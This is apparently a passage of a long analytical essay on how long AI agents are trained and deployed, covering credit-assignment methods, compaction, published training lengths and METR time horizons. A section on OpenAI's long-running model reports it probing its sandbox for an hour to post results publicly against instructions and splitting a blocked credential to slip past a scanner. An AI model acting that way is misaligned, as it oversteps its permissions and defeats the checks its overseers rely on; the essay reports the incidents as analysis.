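GiGPO has a mixed record on search tasks that reward longer work. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents for BrowseComp-Plus, a test of answering hard questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. GiGPO scored 38.2 per cent to GRPO's 33.3 with a 32-billion-parameter model, but 26.1 to GRPO's 27.7 with an 8-billion-parameter one. On GAIA, a test of research questions, a smaller model scored 23.4 per cent before training, 34.3 after GRPO and only 13.3 after GiGPO. On BrowseComp-Plus,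 the 8-billion-parameter GiGPO agent took 6.7 turns on average, compared with 10.8 under GRPO, and never opened a document containing the evidence it needed. GiGPO's preference for early success may have taught the agent to stop searching too soon. However, the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, who had less reason to tune GiGPO carefully.

### Milestone rewards

GiGPO and hindsight methods redistribute one final score. Milestone rewards add information by scoring the agent when it reaches defined points in the task. BEACON, a 2026 method, uses them. For the software repair, the milestones might be reproducing the fault, finding the faulty function, passing the tests that failed before, and passing all the others. Suppose each takes 50 steps and the agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. A single score after 200 steps carries 0.57 bits on average. Scores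 at every milestone until the first failure carry about 2.1 bits and show which quarter of the attempt went wrong. The agent can also start learning before it has completed the task, as long as it sometimes reaches the first milestone.

The developer has to know the milestones and be able to check them. It is easy to check whether a failing test now passes, but harder to check a design decision, because a bad one may look fine for weeks. An agent can also learn to reach milestones without finishing the task. For example, a reward for each additional passing test might favour a patch that passes nine easy tests in a way that makes the tenth impossible to pass.

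Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, removes one form of this problem. The developer chooses a function that gives each state a value, and the agent receives the change in that value as reward at each step, so it loses points when it moves to a lower-valued state. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the same total on every route between two states, so the agent gains nothing by taking detours to collect points. The theory doesn't determine which function to choose. GraphHCA's log Φ is one candidate, and unlike a list of milestones, it comes from the agent's own successes and failures.

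### Training on episodes longer than the context window

Better credit assignment does not help if the episode has to stop when the context window is full. Developers have long used compaction to keep deployed agents running, usually with a model not trained to write good summaries. In *CompactionRL*, Li and colleagues first measured how much the summaries matter by using GLM-4.7-Flash for every software repair task and changing only the model that wrote its summaries. The success rate ranged from 49.0 to 55.5 per cent.

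CompactionRL makes the summary part of what the agent learns. Training proceeds in these steps:

1. The agent works normally until fewer than 10,240 tokens remain in its window. With a window of 80,000 tokens, that happens after about 70,000.
2. A fixed instruction then asks the model to summarise the work so far, including the original request, the files it examined or changed, the errors it met and what remains to be done.
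3. The agent continues in a fresh context that contains its basic instructions, the summary and the last two turns word for word. It can do this up to three times, so an episode can fill four windows.
4. Tests score the finished work, and that one score becomes the reward for every segment of the episode, including the summaries. There is no separate reward for a good summary, because a hand-designed measure might miss the details that later work depends on.
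5. A critic turns the reward into an advantage for each token, and the update gives every token equal weight.

Weighting every token equally matters because summaries are much shorter than stretches of work. If each segment counted equally, a token in a summary would have far more influence than a token elsewhere, and episodes with more compactions would dominate the update. Weighting by segment cut the larger model's score on software repair from 66.4 to 60.0 per cent, almost back to its starting score.

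Li and colleagues trained GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) with a 64,000-token window and GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters) with an 80,000-token window. They tested both on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the agent completes varied tasks by typing commands. All agents in the table could compact their history during the test.

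| Training | SWE-bench, Flash | SWE-bench, Air | Terminal-Bench, Flash | Terminal-Bench, Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 59.8% | 13.5% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 48.2% | 62.5% | 12.4% | 23.6% |
| With compaction, summaries not trained | 54.5% | 64.5% | 12.4% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL | 56.0% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 26.2% |

CompactionRL gained 5.5 and 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, and 6.7 and 4.9 on Terminal-Bench. Much of the gain on SWE-bench Verified came from practice at working from summaries, but nearly all of the gain on Terminal-Bench appeared only when the model was also trained on writing the summaries. Its summaries then became longer and more detailed over training, whereas they became shorter if the model was trained only on working from them.

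A poor summary can mislead an agent. In one case, an agent trained without compaction recorded an old database error in its summary as the current state of the tests, although a later test had passed. After the compaction, it kept debugging a problem that no longer existed, and it failed the task. In the representative case that Li and colleagues describe, CompactionRL's agent recorded which attempts to write a file had failed and how they had damaged it, so the next segment could begin by repairing the file.

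GLM-4.5-Air scored 64.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified when trained and tested with a 160,000-token window and no compaction, lower than the 66.4 per cent for CompactionRL with windows half that size. But many of the test tasks were too short to need compaction. Only 79 of the 200 triggered it in at least one of two trained agents that Li and colleagues compared. On tasks where both agents compacted, CompactionRL succeeded on 38.1 per cent and the other agent on 28.6 per cent. These percentages equal 8 and 6 out of 21, so they may come from very few tasks.

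Li and colleagues report that the method is already part of the reinforcement learning for GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model. The context window therefore no longer firmly limits the length of training episodes, even for large models. Episode length now depends more on the cost of generating tokens and on how well credit passes between segments.

### How much of the final reward reaches the first segment

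CompactionRL processes each segment separately and puts the episode's final reward at the end of every one. Without a correction, the first segment would look as if it had ended in success or failure itself, when three more windows of work might have followed. Li and colleagues therefore shrink the advantages in earlier segments:

A_corrected = λ^N · A_local

N is the number of tokens that the agent wrote in later segments, and λ is the setting in generalized advantage estimation that controls how fast the final reward fades. The paper sets λ = 1 − 1/(1.5 l) but defines l only as "the response length", which could mean the length of the whole episode or of a single segment, and the difference is large.

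If l is the length of the whole episode, the final reward reaches the first token with a weight of about e^(−1/1.5), or 0.51. If l is the length of one segment, the weight is about 0.26 for an episode of two equal segments and e^(−4/1.5), or 0.07, for an episode of four. On either reading of l, success at the end of the episode directly reinforces what the agent did at the beginning, whereas a fixed λ of 0.999 would leave a weight of less than one part in 10^17 after 40,000 tokens.

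The critic would normally offset some of the fading, because a change in its prediction right after an action counts in full. CompactionRL's correction shrinks this contribution too, because it multiplies the entire local advantage. In the first of four equal segments, a tool call that would normally get a credit of 0.3 from the critic would get about 0.18 if l is the length of the episode and 0.04 if l is the length of a segment. Early actions therefore get smaller updates even when the critic estimates their value correctly.

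Credit from the critic also stops at the boundary between segments. Suppose a summary leaves out the location of the faulty file, and the critic's prediction drops as soon as the agent starts from the new context. An exact calculation would attribute that drop to the summary. In CompactionRL, the summary's advantage instead depends on the final reward and on predictions made before the new context begins. Li and colleagues call their correction an approximation and say the exact version would prevent them from processing segments in parallel.

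The approximation still helps. Without it, GLM-4.5-Air scored 3.4 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 3.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench. SUPO, an earlier method based on GRPO, gives every segment the same advantage, with no fading. It scored 61.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, 4.6 points below CompactionRL. A reward that reaches the first action at full strength may therefore be less useful than one that fades, because it also brings the noise from everything in between.

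### More direct signals for summaries

A final score says little about a summary when a hundred actions come after it. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a signal that arrives sooner. They start from the idea that an agent should behave the same way after reading a good summary as it would with its full history. After a compaction, the agent works from the summary as usual. The system then runs the same model over the same actions with the original history restored, and measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

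D = Σ KL( π(· | summary) ‖ π(· | full history) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The sum covers the tokens the agent writes until the next compaction or the end of the episode. Training rewards the summary for a small D and also pushes the later actions towards what the model would have done with its full history.

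Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with a 32,000-token window and up to three compactions. RECAP scored 62.8 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus and 51.1 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2 and 46.8 per cent for GRPO with compaction and only the final reward. GRPO with a 128,000-token window and no compaction did slightly better than RECAP on BrowseComp-Plus, at 63.8 per cent, and clearly better on SWE-bench Verified, at 55.5 per cent.

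Rewarding the summary without training the later actions lowered the score on BrowseComp-Plus by 1.5 points and raised it on SWE-bench Verified by 1.1. Training only the later actions raised the scores by 2.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. Doing both raised them by more than the sum of the two separate effects, perhaps because a summary can preserve the agent's behaviour only if the agent has learned to use it.

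RECAP uses the agent's behaviour with its full history as the standard. If a summary improved the later work by dropping an early wrong guess, D would penalise the summary, and only the final reward would favour it. The model must also read the old history and the new actions together during training, so it has to handle nearly twice the working window.

Self-Credit, a method from Yin and colleagues, uses summaries to decide which earlier actions deserve credit. When the agent compacts its history, it must cite the turns that contained important evidence. In a successful attempt, the cited turns get a larger share of the credit. An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the system checks the citations against other attempts at the same question. It increases the credit further if at least two successful attempts cite a similar turn and no failed attempt does. If a failed attempt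 also cites it, the extra credit disappears. A turn gets a stronger penalty if at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful attempt does.

On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit scored 47.0 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter model and 40.6 with an 8-billion-parameter one, 5.6 and 8.5 points above the best competing method. The test has only 83 questions, so these leads amount to about five and seven questions, though they are averages over three runs. Without the penalty for repeated failures, the scores fell to 34.9 and 26.5, and the smaller model learned to search excessively without settling on an answer. Replacing the agent's citations with random ones lowered the scores to 38.6 and 32.5.

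Each weight in Self-Credit multiplies the advantage of the whole attempt, so it can change the size of an update but not its direction. A sound search in a failed attempt therefore still becomes less likely, whereas GiGPO could make it more likely. But Self-Credit matches searches that found many of the same documents, so it doesn't need two attempts to reach exactly the same state. Such overlap is common even when the attempts otherwise differ.

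### Starting short and lengthening the episode

A length curriculum trains on short episodes first and lengthens them as the agent improves. AgentGym-RL, a 2025 framework for training agents over many turns, limits how many times the agent can interact with its environment and raises the limit in stages. AgentGym-RL reports that a high limit from the start brought quick gains followed by collapse, while a low limit throughout gave stable training that levelled off early. Under a high limit, an agent early in training takes mostly aimless steps, each of which adds noise to the gradient. Under a low limit, any attempt that needs more steps fails however good it was, so the first stage can teach only what the agent is able to finish quickly.

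Motwani and colleagues (2025) join short mathematics problems into chains, so that the answer to one supplies a number needed in the next. They reward only the final answer and lengthen the chains as training continues. According to their analysis, this can require exponentially fewer samples than training on full-length chains from the beginning.

The saving comes from keeping the pass rate near one half, where a score carries the most information. A model that solves 80 per cent of single problems completes a chain of three about half the time, but a chain of 32 only about once in 1,260 attempts. The developer can start with short chains and lengthen them as the model becomes more reliable.

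This works because a long chain requires the same skill as a short one, plus keeping track of earlier results. Chained problems have the serial structure that METR uses to define a long task, since no one can start the tenth problem before solving the ninth. But each link has a right answer that doesn't depend on what comes later. A real project also contains choices that seem reasonable at the time and cause serious problems much later, such as a way of storing data that fails once there are many users. Short episodes end before those problems appear. A curriculum can prepare an agent to reach the stage where they matter, but the agent can learn from the final reward to avoid them only if episodes are long enough to include them.

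### What each method does to the credit horizon

One way to sort these methods is by whether changing the final score of a long episode from 1 to 0 would change the update to the first action.

| Method | Reach of the final score | Additional local signal |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Whole episode, at equal strength | None |
| GiGPO and HCAPO | Whole episode, with extra credit for success that comes sooner | None |
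| GraphHCA | Whole episode, partly through the estimated chance of success | None |
| Self-Credit | Whole episode, at greater strength for cited turns | None |
| CompactionRL | All segments, with a weight of about 0.5 or less at the first token | None |
| RECAP | All segments | Change in behaviour, up to the next compaction |
| Milestone rewards | Depends on whether later scores count for earlier actions | A score at each milestone |
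| Length curricula | Whole episode, which grows during training | None |

Most of the methods spread credit for the final outcome over the whole episode and differ in how they divide it. With these methods, lengthening the episodes also lengthens the credit horizon. This weakens the first premise of the short-episode argument, that difficulty keeps training horizons short. The third premise also gives the argument less support, because even if training selects for coherence only within the span it rewards, that span now extends across several context windows.

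A signal can arrive quickly and still have a long credit horizon. GraphHCA and a well-trained critic can credit an action as soon as it happens, but they base that credit on how the action changes the chance of eventual success, so an agent would still earn more by giving up a small gain now for a better result at the end. RECAP's summary signal has a shorter horizon because nothing after the next compaction affects it, but RECAP adds it to a final reward that covers the whole episode.

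Among these methods, only milestone rewards could separate the length of an episode from the period over which an action's consequences affect its training. A developer could run an episode of several days, score each hour's work separately, and let no later score affect an earlier action. The agent would practice long tasks, while each update depended on about an hour of consequences. Some developers might choose this deliberately to keep agents short-sighted. However, training would not correct an action whose harm appears two hours later, unless the person or program scoring the action's hour predicts that harm.

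## How long training episodes and deployed runs are now

Compaction lets a training episode run longer than one context window, but it is hard to find out how long episodes are in practice. Some developers publish a limit and a few publish an average, but as Ord noted, the largest laboratories usually publish neither.

### Published training lengths

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero on attempts of up to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates, then up to 65,536 tokens through update 10,400. Accuracy and answer length both jumped when the limit was raised, so the old limit had probably been cutting off attempts that would have succeeded. In these episodes, the model reasoned and then answered without using tools.

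Episodes are often much shorter than the limit. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, reports that Light-R1's answers settled at about 9,000 tokens under a limit of 24,000, and DAPO's settled at about 5,000 under a limit of 16,000.

For agents, the token limit also covers the text that tools return. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes training small planning agents with a limit of 30,000 tokens and 60 tool calls. Which limit an agent reaches first depends on how much text each call returns. In the TraceLab sessions, the context grew by about 1,800 tokens a turn. At that rate, an agent would reach 30,000 tokens after about 20 calls.

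Li and colleagues allowed GLM-4.5-Air about 320,000 tokens over four context windows, but it wrote only about 40,000 in an average training episode. In tests before training, the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash compacted its history about 1.1 times per task, so a typical attempt used about two of its four windows. They don't give the limit for the larger GLM-5.2.

The newest figures come from *K2-Horizon* (2026), which the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published in November. The developers used reinforcement learning to train five copies of their largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, each on a different kind of task, and then merged the copies. The training window was 64,000 tokens for scientific reasoning, 96,000 for search, and 128,000 for knowledge work, tool use and instruction following. Earlier training had already extended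 the model's window to 512,000 tokens, so reinforcement learning used at most a quarter of it. Some developers were already using 128,000-token windows for reinforcement learning in early 2025, so this limit has not grown much since.

All the reinforcement learning for the 375-billion-parameter model took 4.7 days, so no episode could have lasted longer than that. On agent tasks, the developers also discarded any episode containing a token from a model version more than five updates old. If a copy made 100 updates in the 4.7 days, or one every 68 minutes, any episode longer than about six hours would have been discarded.

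Because of two other rules, the model was updated on shorter episodes than the agent attempted. If an agent ran out of context, its score still counted towards the group's average, but its tokens did not contribute to the update. If a container or another part of the system failed during an episode, the developers dropped the whole group of attempts. They note that such failures are linked to long or tool-heavy episodes.

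The largest published window is that of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi (2026) announced a context window of 1 million tokens and said that training particularly emphasized long, difficult tasks. A newsletter summary, *Kimi K3*, reports that the reinforcement learning also used a 1-million-token context. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, this training ran in 51 million sandboxes (isolated virtual machines). If each sandbox had hosted one episode that filled the window, the episodes would have totaled 51 trillion tokens, more than three times the number used to pre-train the largest K2-Horizon model. Most episodes were therefore probably much shorter than 1 million tokens.

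*Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the coding model as OpenAI's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction, but it doesn't give the number of windows or a length in tokens or hours. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts and that the company trained a model to remember them better, but it doesn't give a length either. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said in an interview published in June 2026 that reinforcement learning then ran over "a week at most".

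In the table, "stated" means the developers announced the figure or set it as a limit, "measured" means they observed it during training, and "inferred" means it follows from other figures.

| Date | Model | Length of training episodes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Up to 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 | Stated |
| Early 2025 | Light-R1 | About 9,000 tokens; limit 24,000 | Average measured, limit stated |
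| Early 2025 | DAPO | About 5,000 tokens; limit 16,000 | Average measured, limit stated |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Several context windows; no figure published | Stated |
| March 2026 | Planning agents with up to 7 billion parameters | Up to 30,000 tokens and 60 tool calls | Stated |
| July 2026 | GLM-4.5-Air | About 40,000 written tokens; limit about 320,000 in total | Average measured, limit stated |
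| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Up to 1 million tokens | Stated, second-hand |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's long-running model | "Long rollouts"; no figure published | Stated |
| November 2026 | K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters | Up to 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, depending on the task | Stated |
| November 2026 | K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters | Less than 4.7 days | Inferred |

The table shows that published training episodes are still mostly in the tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The most capable closed models may train on much longer ones, but there are no public figures for them. The table can't be used to estimate a growth rate, because it mixes small academic models with some of the largest open ones, and length limits with average lengths.

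### How long agents run in use

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can work for hours at a time and over millions of tokens in a single task, and that it worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to handle engineering tasks that span twenty-four hours* points out that OpenAI gave no details of the tasks behind the 24-hour figure, so nobody outside the company can check how much of that time was useful work.

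In its July 2026 post, OpenAI writes that the actions of long-running models may unfold "over hours, days, or even weeks". The post concerns an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff access to it, saw behaviour that its existing evaluations had not caught, and paused access.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit publicly on GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, and earlier models had given up at this point. This model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and made the submission. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential,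 so the model split it into two pieces and reassembled them while its program ran.

OpenAI attributes these failures to persistence, which gives a model more chances to take unwanted actions. But the search for a weakness took only an hour, well within the length of training episodes that open developers already use, so an agent can be persistent enough to cause trouble without running for days. OpenAI responded with a second system that watches the whole sequence of actions and can pause the run, and with new evaluations based on the incidents. It argues that evaluations should match the length of real runs, which implies its earlier ones did not.

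Kimi reports that K3 designed a computer chip in a single 48-hour run without human help. The model built, optimised and verified the design with open-source tools. The chip is meant to run a very small language model, and in simulation it generated more than 8,700 tokens a second. Kimi chose this example to show what K3 can do, and it doesn't report how many similar runs failed.

If K3 worked at the average pace of the agents in the TraceLab sessions, it would have made roughly 7,500 tool calls in 48 hours. The calls, their output and the model's own writing would have come to roughly 11 million tokens, enough to fill its context window 11 times.

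### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's time horizons are the most widely cited measure of the length of task agents can complete, but they are expressed as the time a skilled human would take. In its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR gave a 50 per cent horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR later reported horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in May, at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

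METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a skilled person needs, then finding the task length at which that chance is one half. This works best when the model passes most of the shorter tasks and fails most of the longer ones. If the model passes most of the longest tasks too, the estimate depends on few results, and small changes in them can move it a lot. "At least 16 hours" is therefore a lower bound, and it can't be used to tell whether progress has sped up or slowed down since.

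The growth rate is also uncertain. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and Anthropic each published later estimates of about four months. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, accepts that METR measured rapid growth but does not treat it as a settled law. It notes that researchers dispute whether the tasks are comparable across generations of models and whether success on them carries over to messier work.

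In one of Kimi's examples, K3 took about two hours to reproduce a set of astrophysics results that Kimi says would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. Counting a week as 40 working hours, the model was 20 to 40 times as fast. At that pace, it would finish a task that takes a skilled human 16 hours in 24 to 48 minutes, which is shorter than the 77-minute software repair. METR's horizons, which are measured in skilled-human time, therefore can't show by themselves that deployed runs are longer than training episodes.

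### Long runs made of shorter ones

Chen and colleagues distinguish between the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and whether information survives from one step or session to the next. This distinction helps in interpreting very long runs, because much of their length can come from the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its history. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, can keep compacting its session until it finishes the task, but it takes in no more text at once than it would in a much shorter run.

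Some long runs are a series of tasks, each short enough to be an ordinary training episode. Suppose a harness divides a software project into 50 repairs, gives each to a fresh copy of the agent, and tests every patch before starting the next. The project may take three days, but no copy works for longer than a training episode. Only the harness's list of repairs connects the work, so the agents can complete the project even though none of them has a three-day goal.

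Compaction creates a closer connection, because the agent writes the summary that guides its later work. An agent trained with up to three compactions has practised passing its plans from one window to the next, but a run with 11 compactions goes beyond its training. A small error that survives each summary could ruin the work by the 11th compaction, even if it may do no harm over the first three.

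How much longer deployed runs are than training episodes therefore depends on which runs are compared. In the TraceLab sessions, agents worked for about 40 minutes on average, so everyday use already fits within published training lengths, but the longest runs don't. If K3's training episodes stayed within one context window, its chip-design run was about 11 times as long as the longest of them. If training also used compaction, the ratio was smaller. For OpenAI's models, the ratio is unknown because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the training length. The second premise of the short-episode argument, that deployment horizons are much longer than training horizons, is probably true of exceptional runs and false of most current use.

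### Whether the gap is widening

Runs that are exceptionally long today may become normal, so growth rates matter as well as present lengths. Suppose, for illustration, that the tasks people give agents double in length every four months, which is eightfold growth a year. Suppose also that each year developers have 5 times as much computing for training, and better methods let them get 3 times as much from it. Useful computing then grows 15-fold a year.

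If the total cost of training rises in proportion to episode length, affordable episodes also become 15 times as long each year, faster than tasks grow. But the cost may rise with the square of length, because longer episodes can have noisier gradients and so require more attempts. In that case, affordable length grows each year by a factor of about 3.9, the square root of 15, which is less than half as fast as tasks grow.

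| Length relative to today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to agents | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| Affordable episodes, cost proportional to length | 15 | 225 | 3,375 |
| Affordable episodes, cost proportional to length squared | 3.9 | 15 | 58 |

If the longest deployed runs are now 10 times as long as training episodes, training would catch up in a little under four years in the favourable case. In the unfavourable case, deployed runs would be about 88 times as long after three years. If cost rises as the k-th power of length, affordable episode length grows by a factor of 15^(1/k) a year. This matches the eightfold annual growth in deployed runs only if k is below about 1.3, so even a modest increase in the number of attempts needed for longer episodes could make affordable episode length grow more slowly than deployed runs.

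The threefold gain in efficiency is one of the weakest assumptions, because such figures come from pre-training. Reinforcement learning for agents is newer, so developers may find improvements faster. But it spends much of its time waiting for tools and slow episodes, and better pre-training methods don't reduce that wait. The favourable case needs efficiency to improve by a factor of at least 1.6 a year. With no improvement, affordable length would grow only fivefold, and training would fall behind even if cost rose in proportion to length.

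The other weak assumption is that an agent always needs the same number of tokens to do an hour of human work. The eightfold growth is in human time, but computing costs depend on tokens. Epoch AI's comparison of two OpenAI models suggests that token use can fall quickly, since the later model needed about a ninth as many tokens to reach a similar score on hard mathematics problems. If the tokens needed for an hour of human work halved every year, training episodes would have to grow only fourfold a year in tokens to keep up, and in the unfavourable case they would grow nearly that fast. If agents used more tokens per hour of human work as tasks became harder, the gap would widen faster.

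Computing may also grow at a different rate from the one assumed. A developer can temporarily increase its computing for reinforcement learning faster than its total computing by taking some from pre-training, but not indefinitely. Developers also may not use extra computing for longer episodes, just as the K2-Horizon developers left at least three-quarters of their model's context window unused.

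### Why clock time could reverse the favourable case

The calculation above leaves out the time each episode takes. Suppose the 77-minute software repair is today's typical training episode, the typical length grows eightfold a year, and agents don't get faster. The table shows how many episodes could then run one after another in 90 days of training.

| | Length of one episode | Successive episodes in 90 days |
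|---|---|---|
| Today | 77 minutes | About 1,680 |
| After 1 year | 10 hours | About 210 |
| After 2 years | 3.4 days | About 26 |
| After 3 years | 27 days | About 3 |

Since more chips don't shorten an episode, agents would have to speed up eightfold every year to keep 1,680 episodes in sequence. Some speedup is possible. The K2-Horizon developers built an add-on that makes text generation up to 2.2 times as fast without changing the results. But that offsets only about four and a half months of eightfold growth, and it doesn't make software builds or tests any faster.

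Agents can also divide the work. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that running tool calls one at a time limits how complex a task can be, because running time rises in proportion to the number of calls. Kimi's later model K3 used more than 20 agents at once to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events. Dividing the work this way is effective when the parts are independent. In the long tasks that METR's measure is meant to capture, later steps depend on earlier ones, so extra agents save less time.

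*GLM-5* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* describe adopting asynchronous training because long agent episodes left GPUs idle. But a limit on staleness reintroduces some of the waiting. If an episode may span only five updates, 10-hour episodes require updates to be at least two hours apart, so about 1,080 updates fit in 90 days. With 27-day episodes, about 16 updates fit in the same period.

Published training runs are still fast. Applied Compute, a company that trains agents, reports completing 50 updates to a coding agent based on Kimi K3 in less than a day. That is less than 29 minutes per update, on a task the company describes as long. If each update had to wait for week-long episodes to finish, the same 50 updates would take almost a year.

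### Work that agents can speed up and outcomes that take months

How much clock time limits training depends on why a task is long. The astrophysics project took a human researcher weeks because people read papers and write programs slowly. The task involved little waiting, so the model could finish it in two hours, and a developer could use similar tasks as training episodes. Much programming, mathematics and data analysis also involves little waiting. Even if METR's horizons reach months of human work, an agent 20 to 40 times as fast as a person would need only days for such tasks.

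Other tasks are long because it takes time to see the outcome, such as the yearly profit in Carlsmith's example, whether patients recover after a long treatment, or whether customers keep using a product. A deployed agent could work on such tasks for months, but its developers could repeat full-length training episodes only a few times a year.

A simulator can replace some of the waiting with computation. In the chip-design run, K3 could check its design's speed within hours, whereas manufacturing and testing the physical chip would probably take months. A reward based on the simulation could therefore train an agent to design chips that do well in the simulator. Simulated performance is a good substitute for real performance where engineers understand the physics and have compared many simulated chips with real ones. Simulated customers, like those in Vending-Bench, are a less reliable substitute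 for real customers.

Recorded history is another possible substitute. A developer could start an agent on an old version of a software project and test its design against the changes users requested over the following three years. The agent would receive three years of requests in a few hours. But those users were responding to the software people had built, and they might have requested different changes to the agent's design. The developer can use the record to check whether the agent prepared for what happened, but not to see all the consequences of the agent's own choices.

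## Whether agents trained on short episodes stay coherent over longer ones

If training episodes remain shorter than the longest deployed runs, the short-episode argument depends on its fourth premise, that coherence learned within the rewarded span doesn't extend far beyond that span. Competence, the ability to keep doing a task correctly, could extend far beyond it even if steady goals don't.

### How short training can lengthen runs

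Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of skilled-human time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

T₅₀ is the length at which it succeeds half the time. It works like the half-life of a radioactive material, because each extra T₅₀ of length halves the chance of success. The length the agent can complete with probability p is

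T_p = T₅₀ · ln p / ln 0.5

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. It is 80 per cent reliable on tasks of up to 19 minutes, and 99 per cent reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds. If training halves its rate of mistakes, the task length it can handle at each success rate doubles, and its success rate on eight-hour tasks rises from 0.4 to 6 per cent. Training only on one-hour tasks could achieve this, as long as the mistakes it removes are the ones that also cause longer tasks to fail.

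Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a model with a constant failure rate fits METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, compared with the 0.32 that a constant failure rate predicts. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

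Other models fit a constant failure rate less well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that the task length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed 50 per cent of the time. A constant failure rate predicts a factor of about three.

### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

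In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had lower failure rates throughout a task, but k had barely changed over the years. The table shows what these values imply.

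| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of T₅₀ | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T₅₀ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Eight times T₅₀ | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A falling failure rate would count against the fourth premise, because agents would do better on very long tasks than their half-lives suggest. However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate seem to fall with length even if it is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and eight hours on the rest. Its overall success rate is 36 per cent on four-hour tasks and 25 per cent on eight-hour ones. A single constant rate that gave 36 per cent at four hours would give 13 per cent at eight. Ord raised the possibility of such a mixture in a footnote to his first paper.

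Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the problem is general. Even a perfectly measured curve, whether Weibull or the type METR uses, can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two attempts at one-hour tasks both succeed equals the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the rate rises, the equivalent single task is shorter than two hours. For a Weibull curve with shape parameter k, its length is 2^(1/k) hours.

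Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, all five leading models showed signs of a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only attempts launched at different times. In the newer release, Zhao could make this stricter comparison for five leading models, and three showed signs of a rising rate. But none of the ten leading models showed these signs when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had measured human completion times rather than estimated them. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change with length, which the data can't confirm.

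A rising failure rate could mean that early errors make later ones more likely. It could also mean that tasks that take people longer are harder for agents per minute, with nothing getting worse during the run. Either way, better reliability lengthens runs, but by less than it would at a constant rate. Halving the failure rate multiplies the length an agent can complete by 2^(1/k), which is 3.2 if k is 0.6, 2 if k is 1, and 1.4 if k is 2.

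### Carrying out a plan for thousands of steps

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how errors build up within a single task. To separate execution (carrying out a plan) from planning (deciding what to do), they gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It needed no outside knowledge and had no decisions to make.

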